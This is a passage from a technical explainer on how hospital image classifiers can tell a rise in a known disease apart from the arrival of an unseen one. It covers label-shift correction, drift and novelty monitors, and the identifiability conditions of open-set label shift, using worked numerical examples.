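| C's share of patients | Images labelled A | Estimated share of A | Error against 50% | A scores that change from B to A | Overall accuracy |
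|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55.4% | 50.6% | 0.6 points | 0.494 to 0.5 | 84.2% |
| 5% | 57.0% | 52.9% | 2.9 points | 0.471 to 0.5 | 80.8% |
| 20% | 63.0% | 61.4% | 11.4 points | 0.386 to 0.5 | 68.0% |

For this classifier, the objection is largely right about the correction. The error is proportional to C's share. When C makes up 1% of the images, the error is smaller than the sampling error in a batch of 1,000 images, which is about 2 points, and very few labels would change.

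It is less convincing for a weaker classifier. Suppose the classifier labels 60% of A images and 40% of B images as A. The equation then divides by 0.2 instead of 0.7, and each C patient counts as 2.75 patients with A. When just 5% of patients have C, the estimate for A is 61.3%, about the same as the better classifier gives when 20% have C.

Rare known classes are also vulnerable. Suppose B makes up 1% of the training data, and the classifier labels 80% of B images and 1% of A images as B. If C arrives at 1% of patients and the classifier labels 80% of C images as B, B's estimated share doubles to almost 2%. This error is only about one percentage point, but the correction uses the ratio of B's estimated share to its training share, which is now 1.99. An image scored 0.35 for B rises to 0.52 and changes label. In a hospital that screens for rare diseases, a new disease can therefore cause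 this error even if it is rare, as long as it is common relative to the known disease it resembles.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of the harm done by missing C. If 1% of 10,000 patients have C, the original classifier misdiagnoses all 100 of them and 15% of the other 9,900, which is 1,485 people. If each mistake does equal harm, missed C cases account for only 6% of the total harm. If missing C does more than about 15 times as much harm as confusing A with B, because C is contagious or quickly fatal, they account for most of it. Every C patient is misdiagnosed with or without the correction, even if it estimates perfectly how common A and B are.

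So C's rarity is a fair reason to accept the estimated proportions when the classifier is good and the known classes are common. It justifies running the classifier with no way to notice C only if missing C does little harm.

### What "robust" estimators tolerate

Several methods are described as robust, but usually to something other than a new class, and none of the three below covers disease C. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, train a single classifier to perform well across a broad family of possible label shifts. Kimura's robustness guarantee covers mistakes in the chosen links between similar classes. Alexandari and colleagues make EM more robust to poor calibration.

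Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, does address new classes, which count there as contamination of the deployment data. The paper proves a bound for the maximum-likelihood estimate, the one EM computes. For k known classes, n deployment images and an ideal classifier, the bound says roughly that

squared error ≤ constant × [unseen share + (k/n) log(n/k)]

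where the error is measured against the proportions among patients with known diseases. A further small term sets the confidence level. The bound holds whatever C looks like, so a small amount of C can't make the estimate arbitrarily bad, provided the known classes are distinct enough.

Lecestre concludes that a new class does no significant damage as long as its share is small compared with (k/n) log(n/k), the part of the error that comes from limited data. With two known diseases, that quantity is 1.2% for 1,000 images and 0.17% for 10,000. The tolerable share shrinks as the hospital collects more data, because sampling error falls while the error from C remains. These figures are only rough guides, since the formula leaves out large constants, but a disease at 5% of patients is clearly outside the range where the theorem guarantees negligible harm.

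Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif (2023), in *Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching*, offer a method that is more robust to certain new classes. They don't expect the confusion-matrix method to be particularly robust, because it converts every new class into some combination of known ones. Their alternative matches the inputs themselves, using a similarity measure called a Gaussian kernel, which falls quickly towards zero as two inputs become less alike. If C's images look very different from those of both A and B, their similarity to either is almost zero and they barely affect the match. The authors also drop the requirement that the known classes' shares sum to one, so C's patients don't have to count as A or B.

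They tested this on artificial data with five known classes and up to 30% contamination from a new class. Their method clearly outperformed the confusion-matrix method when the new class lay far from the known ones, but it had no such advantage when the new class lay in the middle of them. The robustness to distant new classes depended heavily on the similarity measure, as another measure, which doesn't fade with distance, did not provide it.

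The same team used measurements of human immune cells, which experts had sorted into ten types, and removed one type at a time from the training data. The missing types made up between 1.2% and 24.1% of the cells. The Gaussian method again estimated proportions more accurately than the confusion-matrix method, especially when the missing type was common. Each cell was described by only seven markers, far fewer numbers than a chest X-ray contains. For X-rays, the hospital would probably need to compute a shorter description of each image first, and the method would remain accurate when C appeared only if those descriptions clearly separated C from A and B.

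## What monitoring methods detect and what they miss

A hospital could avoid the wrong correction if its monitoring showed which change had occurred, but few monitoring methods are designed to do that. Batch tests compare a group of recent images with reference data. They generally react to both a rise in B and the arrival of C, without distinguishing them. Novelty scores rate one image at a time. They react only to C when read individually, but can also react to a rise in B when averaged or counted across images. Error monitors estimate how often the classifier is wrong, either from a few true labels or from disagreement between models.

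### Batch tests

Because whole images are hard to compare directly, batch tests usually compare a few numbers from each image, such as the classifier's scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common one, takes one score at a time. At each possible value, it compares the fraction of images scoring below that value in the recent window with the fraction in the reference data, then measures the largest gap. A classifier with ten classes needs ten such tests, and each could raise a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. An overall level of 0.05 becomes 0.005 for each test.

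The test either raises an alarm or does not, and an alarm does not indicate the cause. In the earlier example, the classifier labelled 63% of images as A both when A had become more common and when class C had appeared, so a test on the predicted labels would have given the same result.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared batch tests in *Failing Loudly*, which monitoring papers from 2025 and 2026 still cite. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), each with ten classes. They altered the test images in several ways, such as adding noise or rotating them, and tested samples of eight sizes, from 10 to 10,000 images, at a significance level of 0.05. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the classifier's scores worked best overall. Their detection accuracy across all the simulated changes was 0.47 with 50 images and 0.79 with 10,000, compared with 0.26 and 0.72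 for the same kind of test on raw pixels.

One of the changes, a knock-out, removed 10%, 50% or all of the images of class 0 from the test data. The best method detected this only 7% of the time with 200 images, 33% with 500, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. These rates are low partly because the change was small. Class 0 makes up about a tenth of the images, so removing 10% of it lowers the expected count in a window of 500 from 50 to about 45, which is well within sampling error. Even removing the whole class raises every other class's share only from 10% to 11.1%. The published rates pool the three amounts, so they probably understate how well the method detects a complete disappearance.

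The knock-out test removes class 0, which is label shift, and involves no unseen class. The classifier's output for class 0 would drop noticeably once the class disappeared, whereas the classifier has no output for a new class. The rate of 0.70 therefore does not estimate how often the same test would detect an unseen class, which could be much higher or lower depending on what the class looked like.

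Changes that affected only 10% of the test data were also hard to detect. With 1,000 images, accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.72 when half the data changed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection might suit such cases better. It is a good choice if 10% of patients have disease C, since each of their images may look unusual, but it would not help if 10% of the patients with A had stopped coming, because every remaining image would look normal. The hospital would therefore already need some idea of what had changed to know whether to use outlier detection.

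Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, ran a similar comparison on 21 tabular datasets. In their knock-out simulation, they removed 25% or 40% of the largest class. With 1,000 samples, a test on the classifier's scores detected this change at a rate of 0.23, and a test on the input features at 0.11. A domain classifier, a second model that learns to tell recent inputs from reference inputs, never detected it. The order reversed when they added a small amount of noise to the features, with detection rates of 1.00 for the domain classifier, 0.96 for the feature test and 0.74 for the score test. Combining the score and feature tests, with thresholds tuned to each dataset, raised the detection rate for the knock-out to 0.34. None of the ten types of change they simulated was an unseen class.

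Tests on predictions become less sensitive as the classifier gets worse. Suppose the hospital's patients go from half A and half B to 25% A and 75% B. With the earlier classifier, which labels 90% of A images and 20% of B images as A, the share labelled A falls from 55% to 37.5%. With a classifier that correctly labels 60% of the images of each disease, that share falls only from 50% to 45%. So the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that proportions have stayed the same, especially if the classifier is poor or the window is small.

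### Novelty scores for single images

A novelty score should be high when an input belongs to no known class. A simple version is one minus the classifier's highest softmax score. Other versions measure how far the image's features lie from those of the training images. The hospital chooses a threshold and flags every image that scores above it. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) closely links methods for handling unseen classes to measures of the classifier's uncertainty.

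If the classifier doesn't change, label shift doesn't affect an individual image's novelty score. An image of disease B gets the same score whether B accounts for 30% of patients or 70%. The score can also flag the first patient with the unseen disease C, whereas a batch test may need hundreds of images. But it can be low for a C image that strongly resembles A, and high for an unusual image of a known disease.

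It can also be high because the images themselves have changed. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared three open-source monitoring libraries on aerial photographs. They trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on two others, keeping only the classes that the collections shared, so no class was unseen. They acknowledge that switching collections combines several kinds of change, and they didn't vary class proportions separately.

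On one pair of collections, the switch lowered a classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 84.4%. Six novelty scores separated old from new photographs with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A threshold that correctly identified 95% of one group misidentified at least 83% of the other. Batch tests on windows of 16 to 64 photographs generally did better, and improved with larger windows, because they can combine weak evidence from many images. These results show that known classes can receive higher scores when they look different, so a high score alone doesn't prove that a new disease is present. They don't show how well the scores would detect a new class.

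### One average with two causes

Since single scores are so noisy, a monitoring system might average them over a day's images. This gives a steadier signal, but the average depends on class proportions even though the individual scores don't. Suppose the mean novelty score is 0.1 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.7 for C. B might score higher than A because its images are more varied. With equal numbers of A and B, the average is

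0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20

If B rises to 75% of patients, the average becomes

0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.25

If C arrives instead and makes up 10%, with A and B at 45% each, it becomes

0.45 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25

More data won't help the hospital tell the two cases apart, because the average score is exactly 0.25 in both. It would only make the alarm more certain. If scores within each disease have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score over 500 images has a standard error of about 0.006, so a rise of 0.05 would trigger almost any test.

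The full set of scores may still differ. In the table, each disease's scores are assumed to follow a bell curve around its mean. The table compares a precise novelty score, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each disease, with an imprecise one, where it is 0.3.

| Patients | Average score | Images above 0.5, precise score | Images above 0.5, imprecise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.20 | 1% | 17% |
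| 25% A, 75% B | 0.25 | 2% | 21% |
| 45% A, 45% B, 10% C | 0.25 | 11% | 23% |

With the precise score, counting the images above 0.5 easily separates the two causes. With the imprecise score, a rise in B increases the share of flagged images by four percentage points and the arrival of C increases it by six, so the hospital could easily mistake a rise in B for a new disease. Label shift therefore doesn't change an image's novelty score, but it does change the number of flags unless the known diseases trigger flags at similar rates.

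### Monitors of error and disagreement

With enough true labels, the hospital could measure the error rate directly, but this might not identify why it had changed. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that accuracy depends on class proportions, so a detector that monitors it can raise an alarm when nothing else has changed. If the classifier is right for 90% of A patients and 80% of B patients, its accuracy is 85% when the diseases are equally common. It falls to 82.5% if B rises to 75% of patients, and to about 82.5% if A and B stay equally common but C arrives and makes up 3% of patients. The labels would distinguish the two cases, because they would contain either more Bs or a diagnosis missing from the classifier's list, but a detector that receives only "right" or "wrong" does not have this information.

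Labels are usually scarce, however. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs at each time step. A second model supplies provisional labels, and the true labels correct its bias. In the simplest version, the estimate is

error on unlabelled inputs, using provisional labels + (error using true labels − error using provisional labels, both on labelled inputs)

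The method raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that the average error since deployment exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance. In one experiment, CIFAR-10 images became increasingly noisy. The average error crossed the limit at step 600, and the method raised an alarm at about step 760. A method that used only the labelled inputs raised one at about step 800, and a method without true labels raised none. In a second experiment, a language model began to receive harder questions. The error crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, or about step 530 when the method used only labelled inputs. Neither experiment included an unseen class or isolated a change in class proportions.

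In principle the method covers disease C, because every labelled C patient counts as an error if the person supplying the labels can enter C. But if the second model can't recognise C either, it will label C images as A or B, often agreeing with the classifier. The true labels still correct the estimate on average, but the unlabelled images add little information. If C makes up 10% of patients, only about one labelled image in ten will show it.

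Averaging the error rate since deployment also delays detection of a class that appears late. Suppose the classifier has run for a year with an error rate of 15%, and C then reaches 10% of patients, which raises the error rate to 23.5%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the average since deployment doesn't cross the limit for another 521 days, even if the hospital labels every image. Restarting the average each month would help, but would create more chances for false alarms.

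Other monitors use disagreement between models instead of labels from deployment. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called D3M. It trains a classifier with many plausible variants of its last layer and records how much the variants disagree with the main classifier on reference data. It raises an alarm when they disagree unusually often on recent data. The variants are expected to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs because the training data constrain their predictions less there.

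With 50 recent inputs, D3M detected 69% of harmful changes on heart disease records from different hospitals, 74% on a newer version of CIFAR-10, and 99% on tissue images from different hospitals. A batch test on the classifier's scores detected 46%, 12% and 87%. In another test, a model trained on hospital records from before 2018 performed about the same on later records, and D3M raised few false alarms. It did raise alarms in a test where patients' ages changed and performance fell. None of these tests involved an unseen class or changed only the class proportions.

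D3M could easily miss disease C. All the variants have outputs only for A and B, so if C closely resembles A, they may all label it A. C's arrival would then lower the rate of disagreement. The theory behind D3M also assumes that the correct label for a given image stays the same after deployment. This assumption fails when an image that would once have been correctly labelled A may now show C.

Some of the same researchers later designed CALD, another disagreement monitor, for models that classify tabular data after reading a set of labelled examples, without retraining (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026, *When to Trust a PFN*). CALD briefly adjusts part of the model to contradict its own predictions on recent data while staying correct on a small set of labelled reference rows. If the recent data resemble the reference rows, these goals conflict and the error on the reference rows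 stays high. If the recent data are different, the model can meet both goals, so an unusually low error on those rows triggers the alarm.

This study is the only one of the four from 2025 and 2026 that isolates a change in class proportions. On ten datasets, the researchers changed the proportions while keeping each class's appearance fixed, and separately changed which labels were correct while leaving the inputs alone. CALD detected the change in proportions with an AUROC of 0.92 to 1.00 on seven datasets, even though the change barely affected accuracy. It missed the change on two others, which contain bank marketing and diabetes patient records, because their classes look so alike that even a large change in proportions hardly alters the inputs. On the last dataset, CALD had trouble even before the researchers changed anything. Changing the labels lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage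 points, but CALD missed this on nine of the ten datasets, where its AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no change.

The changed labels were a pure concept shift, which no monitor can detect from inputs alone. A monitor has a better chance of detecting the arrival of C, since it usually changes the inputs.

An appendix to the CALD study lists novel classes as untested and describes them as a special case of label shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, also illustrates label shift with a diagram in which a new class appears. Because of this terminology, a reader could mistake CALD's high scores on label shift for evidence that it detects new classes, but the experiment only changed the proportions of known classes.

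### Is one alarm and a human review enough?

A hospital might accept an alarm that doesn't identify its cause. A radiologist looking through recent images could recognise a disease that isn't on the classifier's list, and could probably also tell if B had only become more common. One sensitive batch test and a competent reviewer would then be enough. Nguyen and colleagues, who developed D3M, similarly recommend that hospitals have data stewards or a governance committee regularly review its alerts.

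This works well if alarms are rare, if the new disease is visible in the images, and if nobody changes the model before the review. It also depends on how many images the reviewer sees. A random sample of 50 will almost certainly include a patient with C if C makes up 10% of patients, but the chance is only 39% if it makes up 1%.

A domain classifier can make a review more likely to find what changed by picking out the images it most confidently identifies as recent. When Rabanser and colleagues applied their tests to MNIST's standard training and test sets, which should have the same distribution, the tests unexpectedly raised an alarm. Many of the images their domain classifier picked out were sixes, and a short inspection showed that the handwriting differed slightly between the two sets. The difference turned out to be harmless. For a hospital with stable class proportions and an occasional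 alarm, this kind of review may well be a better use of effort than a more elaborate monitor.

False alarms on unchanged data needn't make monitoring impractical if a hospital chooses its test carefully. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on unchanged census data. The population stability index, a measure common in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on only 1.6 days on average with 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged 0.4 false alarms or fewer at every batch size. That is surprisingly low, and a hospital shouldn't count on so few, because even one test a day at the 0.05 level should produce about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days.

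Constant changes in class proportions are a bigger problem, because they are real and a good test will detect them. If A falls from 50% to 45% of patients, the earlier classifier's accuracy drops from 85% to 84.5%, which hardly matters, and the share of images it labels A drops from 55% to 51.5%. With a large reference set, a test at the 0.05 level detects this drop about 35% of the time in a window of 500 images, and more than 99% of the time in a window of 4,000. Larger windows reduce the effect of chance, but they make an alarm about a harmless change almost certain.

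The CALD study suggests that such alarms could be common. On seven of its datasets, the change either lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points or raised it. A kernel-based batch test and a nearest-neighbour novelty score each raised an alarm in virtually every run on five of the seven. CALD did better overall but still raised an alarm in almost every run on two. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each of 50 images after every alarm, daily alarms take up 50 hours in a 30-day month. Singh warns of alarm fatigue, in which engineers start to ignore alerts or switch them off.

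If a seasonal rise in B already triggers an alarm every day, the arrival of C triggers the same alarm, so even a reviewer who checks every alarm has no reason to look harder that day. The hospital could stop the repeated alarms by comparing new images with last month's instead of the original reference data. Oda's monitor does this by replacing its reference data with recent data after each alarm. But if the reviewer has missed C's arrival, the new reference data will contain C, and the test will then treat C as normal even though the classifier still has no label for it.

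## When unlabelled data can separate the two changes

With enough images to eliminate sampling error, the hospital would know exactly how common each kind of image was, both for each disease in the training data and among current patients as a whole. It still might not be able to work out how many patients have A, B and the new disease C. A quantity is identifiable if only one value fits both the data and the assumptions. If several values fit, more unlabelled images or a better algorithm won't show which is right.

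Garg and colleagues study identifiability for open-set label shift, meaning label shift with a possible unseen class. The hospital wants each class's share of current patients, including C's, and a classifier that can output C. The shares are the hard part. Once the hospital has them, it can subtract the known diseases from the deployment images, and the remainder shows what C looks like:

p_t(x|C) = [p_t(x) − p_t(A) p_s(x|A) − p_t(B) p_s(x|B)] / p_t(C)

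Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each disease for each image.

Two older problems are special cases of this one. If C's share is zero, the problem is ordinary label shift. If there is only one known class, it is positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, which uses labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of that class with others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, give an example from ecology, where researchers have confirmed sightings of a species and unlabelled records from the wider region. Label shift alone is solvable if the classifier can tell the known classes apart, so the difficulty comes from the unseen class and arises even with one known class.

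### Many answers to the same data

Suppose A is the only known disease and every image is either clear or cloudy. Half of A images are clear, but only 25% of images from current patients are. If A looks the same as before, some patients must have something else, because A alone would produce 50% clear images, but the data don't determine how many patients do.

| Share of patients with A | Clear images left for C | Cloudy images left for C | What C would look like |
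|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | always cloudy |
| 20% | 15% | 65% | 18.75% clear, 81.25% cloudy |
| 0% | 25% | 75% | 25% clear, 75% cloudy |

Every share of A from 0% to 50% fits perfectly. A share of 60% does not, because clear images of A would then make up 30% of all images, and only 25% of images are clear. Liu and colleagues show that the same is true with any number of known classes. If all their shares are multiplied by the same factor between 0 and 1, some unseen class can always make up the difference. The factor from the first row to the second is 0.4.

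The data show that at least half the patients have something other than A, provided only that A looks the same as before. But if C happens to look like a mixture of A and B, the deployment images exactly match some mixture of known diseases, so they are consistent with no patient having C.

The hospital has to assume something about C to get a single answer. If it assumes that C never produces clear images, then all the clear images come from A, and A's share must be 50%. A more general version of this assumption, irreducibility, rules out any C whose appearance is a mixture that includes A's. This excludes the C in the second row, which is a mixture of 37.5% A's appearance and 62.5% purely cloudy images.

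Under either assumption, the hospital picks the largest share of A that fits the data, so it underestimates the share of C if the assumption is wrong. If the second row were true, for example, 80% of patients would have C but the hospital would report 50%.

### Conditions that select one answer

With several known diseases, the hospital also has to tell them apart. Garg and colleagues give three conditions, each about a set of inputs that C never produces.

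Weak positivity requires a set W of inputs such that

p_t(W|C) = 0, and the matrix of p_s(x|y), with a row for each x in W and a column for each known class y, has full column rank

Full column rank means that no known class's column is a weighted sum of the others, so two different sets of known shares can't produce the same images within W. Garg and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary if every class is present. If it fails, some adjustment to the known shares, such as slightly more A and slightly less B, changes nothing among the images that C never produces. C can produce all the other images, so a small change in its assumed appearance can cancel the adjustment there, and a second set of shares fits the same data.

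Weak positivity isn't sufficient, however, because the hospital doesn't know which images belong in W. Garg and colleagues construct an example with five kinds of image:

| Kind of image | Share of A images | Share of B images | Share of deployment images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 56% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 10% | 4% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 30.5% |

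If C never produces kinds 3 and 4, the only answer is 30% A, 30% B and 40% C. If C never produces kinds 1 and 2, the only answer is 19% A, 50% B and 31% C. Both answers fit the table exactly and satisfy weak positivity. However, A and B are equally common in the first answer, while B is more than twice as common as A in the second.

In another of their examples, with four kinds of image, only one of the six pairs gives a valid answer, so weak positivity is sometimes enough. A hospital could check this by trying every combination only if its data were very simple, because ten known classes and 100 kinds of image give about 17 trillion combinations.

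Strong positivity removes the ambiguity by requiring each known disease to have a distinctive sign. For every known class j, there must be some input x that only j produces:

p_s(x|j) > 0, and p_t(x|i) = 0 for every other class i, including C

The frequency of that sign then gives j's share directly. Elsewhere other classes can only add images, so the ratio of deployment frequency to frequency within j can't be lower:

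p_t(j) = the smallest value of p_t(x) / p_s(x|j), over inputs with p_s(x|j) > 0

Suppose 60% of A images show a ring, 60% of B images show a band, and the remaining A and B images show neither. C images normally show neither. The hospital estimates A's share by dividing the frequency of rings by 0.6, estimates B's share the same way from bands, and assigns the remainder to C.

| Current patients | Ring | Band | Neither | Estimated A, B, C |
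|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% A, 75% B | 15% | 45% | 40% | 25%, 75%, 0% |
| 40% A, 40% B, 20% C | 24% | 24% | 52% | 40%, 40%, 20% |
| The same, but 30% of C images show a ring | 30% | 24% | 46% | 50%, 40%, 10% |

The first two rows show the two changes the hospital wants to tell apart, and the calculation separates them correctly. In the third row, C sometimes produces what looks like A's sign, so the condition fails and the hospital counts only half the C patients. The wrong answer fits the images perfectly, so the hospital could not detect the error from the data.

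Even when the estimate is right, it may not help much in diagnosing individual patients. In the second row, an image with neither sign has a 38% chance of being C and a 31% chance of being each of the others, so the hospital would know that a fifth of its patients had a new disease but couldn't tell which ones.

The other sufficient condition, separability, allows A and B to overlap, but C must never produce an input that either of them could produce. The known classes must again have full column rank. Any image that a known disease could produce then comes from a known disease, so the hospital can solve for the known diseases' shares as in ordinary label shift.

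For example, suppose 70% of A images show spots and 30% show streaks, while for B the figures are 20% and 80%. Neither disease has a sign of its own, so strong positivity fails. If current images are 36% spots, 44% streaks and 20% something never seen before, the hospital solves

0.7a + 0.2b = 0.36 and 0.3a + 0.8b = 0.44

and gets 40% A, 40% B and 20% C. If a quarter of C images actually show spots, the observed figures become 41%, 44% and 15%. The same equations then give 48% A, 37% B and 15% C.

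When there are more kinds of image than known classes, the data can sometimes contradict separability. In the five-image example, if C produced neither kind 1 nor kind 2, the frequencies of those kinds would fix the shares at 19% A and 50% B. Kind 3 would then make up 8.8% of the images, but it actually makes up 9.0%. Detecting such a small gap would take a very large sample.

### Partial overlap

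Real diseases rarely have signs that no other disease produces. Liu and colleagues object that such conditions are hard to enforce in practice and fail for common distributions such as the normal (bell curve), which is above zero everywhere. Garg and colleagues consider strong positivity the more natural of the two sufficient conditions for many benchmark datasets, and methods that rely on it were more stable in their early experiments.

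The objection is correct about the exact conditions, but small departures from them often do little harm. Suppose scores are normally distributed for each disease, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for A and 2 for C, and 80% of patients have A. About 16% of A patients score below −1, compared with 0.1% of C patients. If we assume that everyone below −1 has A, and divide their share of all patients by the share of A patients who score that low, we estimate that 80.2% of patients have A, close to the true 80%.

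If C is centred on 0.5 instead, the same calculation gives 88%, and C's estimated share falls from 20% to 12%. Using only scores below −2 improves the estimate of A to 85%, but only about 2% of images score that low. The amount of overlap matters more than whether there is any, so a new disease's share is difficult to estimate when the disease closely resembles a known one.

Liu and colleagues replace assumptions about where C can't occur with one about its mathematical form. Every class's distribution, including C's, must equal the distribution of one known class multiplied by an exponential function of chosen features:

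p(x|k) = p(x|0) × exp(α_k + β_k · φ(x))

Here class 0 is the reference class, φ(x) is the list of features, and α_k and β_k are numbers to estimate. For images, the features might come from a pretrained neural network. The formula lets C overlap with every known disease. But the hospital has to assume the formula holds for a disease it has never seen, and very simple data contain too little information to use it. For example, if images are only clear or cloudy, any C that produces both kinds fits the formula.

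### When known diseases change in appearance

All the conditions so far assume that A and B look the same as before. In the rings and bands example, suppose that patients are half A and half B, with no C. The A patients are now younger, and only 48% of their images show the ring instead of 60%. Rings then appear in 24% of all images and bands in 30%. Dividing each by 0.6 gives estimates of 40% A and 50% B, so the hospital wrongly concludes that 10% of its patients have a new disease.

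Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, use "background shift" for any change in the distribution of the known classes, whether in proportions or in appearance. In symbols, the known part of the deployment data no longer matches the training data:

p_t(x, y | y is known) ≠ p_s(x, y)

Label shift is one kind of background shift, and so is a change in the mix of subtypes within a disease.

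Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) wrote in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* that no existing algorithm offered a guarantee of detecting unseen classes under general assumptions. Wald and Saria (2023) proved in *Birds of an Odd Feather* that no algorithm can offer one without assumptions about how the data may change. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which its expected error is at least 50%, even though some classifier would solve that problem perfectly.

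Chaudhari and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that this remains true even if strong positivity holds. Their proof uses only four kinds of image. For example, 99% of A images can be kind 1 and 1% kind 4, while 99% of B images are kind 2 and 1% are kind 3. C never produces kinds 1 or 2, so each known disease has a kind of image that no other disease produces.

Suppose that half the deployment images are kind 3 and half are kind 4. In one possible world, patients with known diseases now produce only kind 3 images, and the kind 4 images come from C. In another, the known diseases produce kind 4 and C produces kind 3. The labelled training data and the unlabelled deployment data are identical in both worlds. Each classification of an image as known or new is right in one world and wrong in the other, so an algorithm with a 20% error rate in one has an 80% error rate in the other. Any algorithm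 therefore has an error rate of 50% or more in at least one of the two worlds.

The calculation for strong positivity would do no better. Because there are no images of kinds 1 or 2, it would put the share of patients with C at 100%, when the true share is 50%.

This is an extreme case, because every known patient now has an image that used to be rare. The lemma rules out a guarantee that holds for all background shifts, but algorithms may still work on the shifts hospitals usually see.

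### Separability and overlap

Chaudhari and colleagues replace strong positivity with two requirements. C must be separable from the known classes, and known diseases in deployment must stay within the range of images that the training data cover:

p_s(x) = 0 wherever p_t(x|C) > 0

p_s(x) > 0 wherever p_t(x | y is known) > 0

The second requirement is overlap. Together, the two requirements imply that any image the training distribution could have produced belongs to a known disease, and any other image is C. This holds even if the known diseases become more or less common or their mix of subtypes changes.

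Chaudhari and colleagues state the first requirement as the existence of a classifier that detects the new class without error in the deployment data. The four-image example meets this requirement and satisfies overlap, yet it has no solution. C must therefore also be separate from the training data, as Wald and Saria state. In the four-image example it isn't, because kinds 3 and 4 both appear in the training data.

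These conditions identify C but not the proportions of A and B. If spots become more common and streaks less common, A may have become more common, or B may have started to produce more spots. A hospital facing background shift could therefore learn that 10% of its patients have a new disease but still have no sound basis for adjusting its scores between the two old ones.

Wald and Saria also relax the conditions. Under their "scarcity of unicorns" assumption, events that were rare in the training data may become only slightly more common among patients with known diseases. The hospital chooses a limit β for "rare", such as 1%. The assumption is that twice the difference in probability, for any such event that a classifier in the chosen family can pick out, is at most ε. Perfect separability isn't necessary, but the guarantee weakens as ε grows:

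error ≤ best possible error + 4ε + terms for the choice of β and the limited amount of data

The guarantee quickly becomes uninformative for a rare disease. If 10% of patients have C, a classifier that never reports C is wrong for only those 10%. The guarantee improves on this only if 4ε is below 10%, so no rare event's probability can differ by more than 1.25 percentage points. An algorithm may do much better than its guarantee, but the hospital would have to show that by experiment.

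### A new disease that resembles an old one

Background shift is a practical concern for hospitals. Wald and Saria describe a Michigan hospital that used a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening complication. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic the tool raised too many alerts, and the hospital eventually turned it off. Patients with a new disease were arriving, but the other patients had changed too. Early on, only people with urgent needs came, and those with longer-term needs and planned operations returned later. The hospital couldn't simply exclude COVID-19 patients, because their diagnoses weren't available when they arrived.

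Exact separability is implausible for a disease like COVID-19, because other lung infections can produce similar chest X-rays. Wald and Saria found comparable overlap in MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records. They treated conditions such as pneumonia and kidney disease as new, using vital signs and laboratory results as inputs. Even a classifier trained on the true labels couldn't achieve nearly perfect separation of these conditions. They suggest that doctors diagnose such patients partly from information the classifier doesn't receive. By contrast, a classifier trained on the true labels was nearly perfect for cell types identified by gene activity.

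Strong positivity is less demanding because it requires only that A and B each have some images unlike any in C, so a new lung infection could resemble many pneumonia X-rays without violating it. But it also relies on those distinctive images staying as common within each disease as before, which is doubtful because the Michigan hospital's patients are changing. It may still be the more reasonable assumption over a short period with stable referrals, but separability and overlap seem a better starting point for a pandemic, provided the hospital treats the result as an approximation.

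The kind of error depends on which condition fails. Suppose overlap holds, C makes up 20% of patients, and 60% of C images look like old cases of pneumonia. The rule flags only the other 40% of C cases, so its estimate of C's share is 8%. That is too low, but the flagged patients do have C, and the hospital learns that something new has arrived. If overlap fails instead, perhaps because a new scanner gives every image an unfamiliar texture, the rule can flag every patient as having a new disease when none do.

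Adding information to the inputs makes one condition easier to meet and the other harder. Laboratory results, added to the X-ray, might distinguish C from pneumonia. But the more detailed the record, the more likely it is that an ordinary patient with A has a combination of values that never appeared in the training data.

The hospital also can't test separability before C arrives. Chaudhari and colleagues tested it in their datasets by training a classifier on labelled examples of the "new" class, and considered an AUROC above 0.98 ideal. One of their three datasets, a collection of product reviews, didn't fully meet that standard. A hospital could run the same test only after doctors had diagnosed enough patients with C, and by then it would already know about the disease.

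## Methods that estimate both changes together

Even if the conditions for separating the two changes hold, the hospital needs an algorithm that works with only a few thousand images and an imperfect classifier. The simplest one treats each known disease as a separate problem and counts whatever is left over as C.

### One problem for each known class

For disease A, the hospital has labelled A images and an unlabelled mixture of A with everything else. This is the PU learning problem:

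p_t(x) = p_t(A) p_s(x|A) + [1 − p_t(A)] p_t(x | not A)

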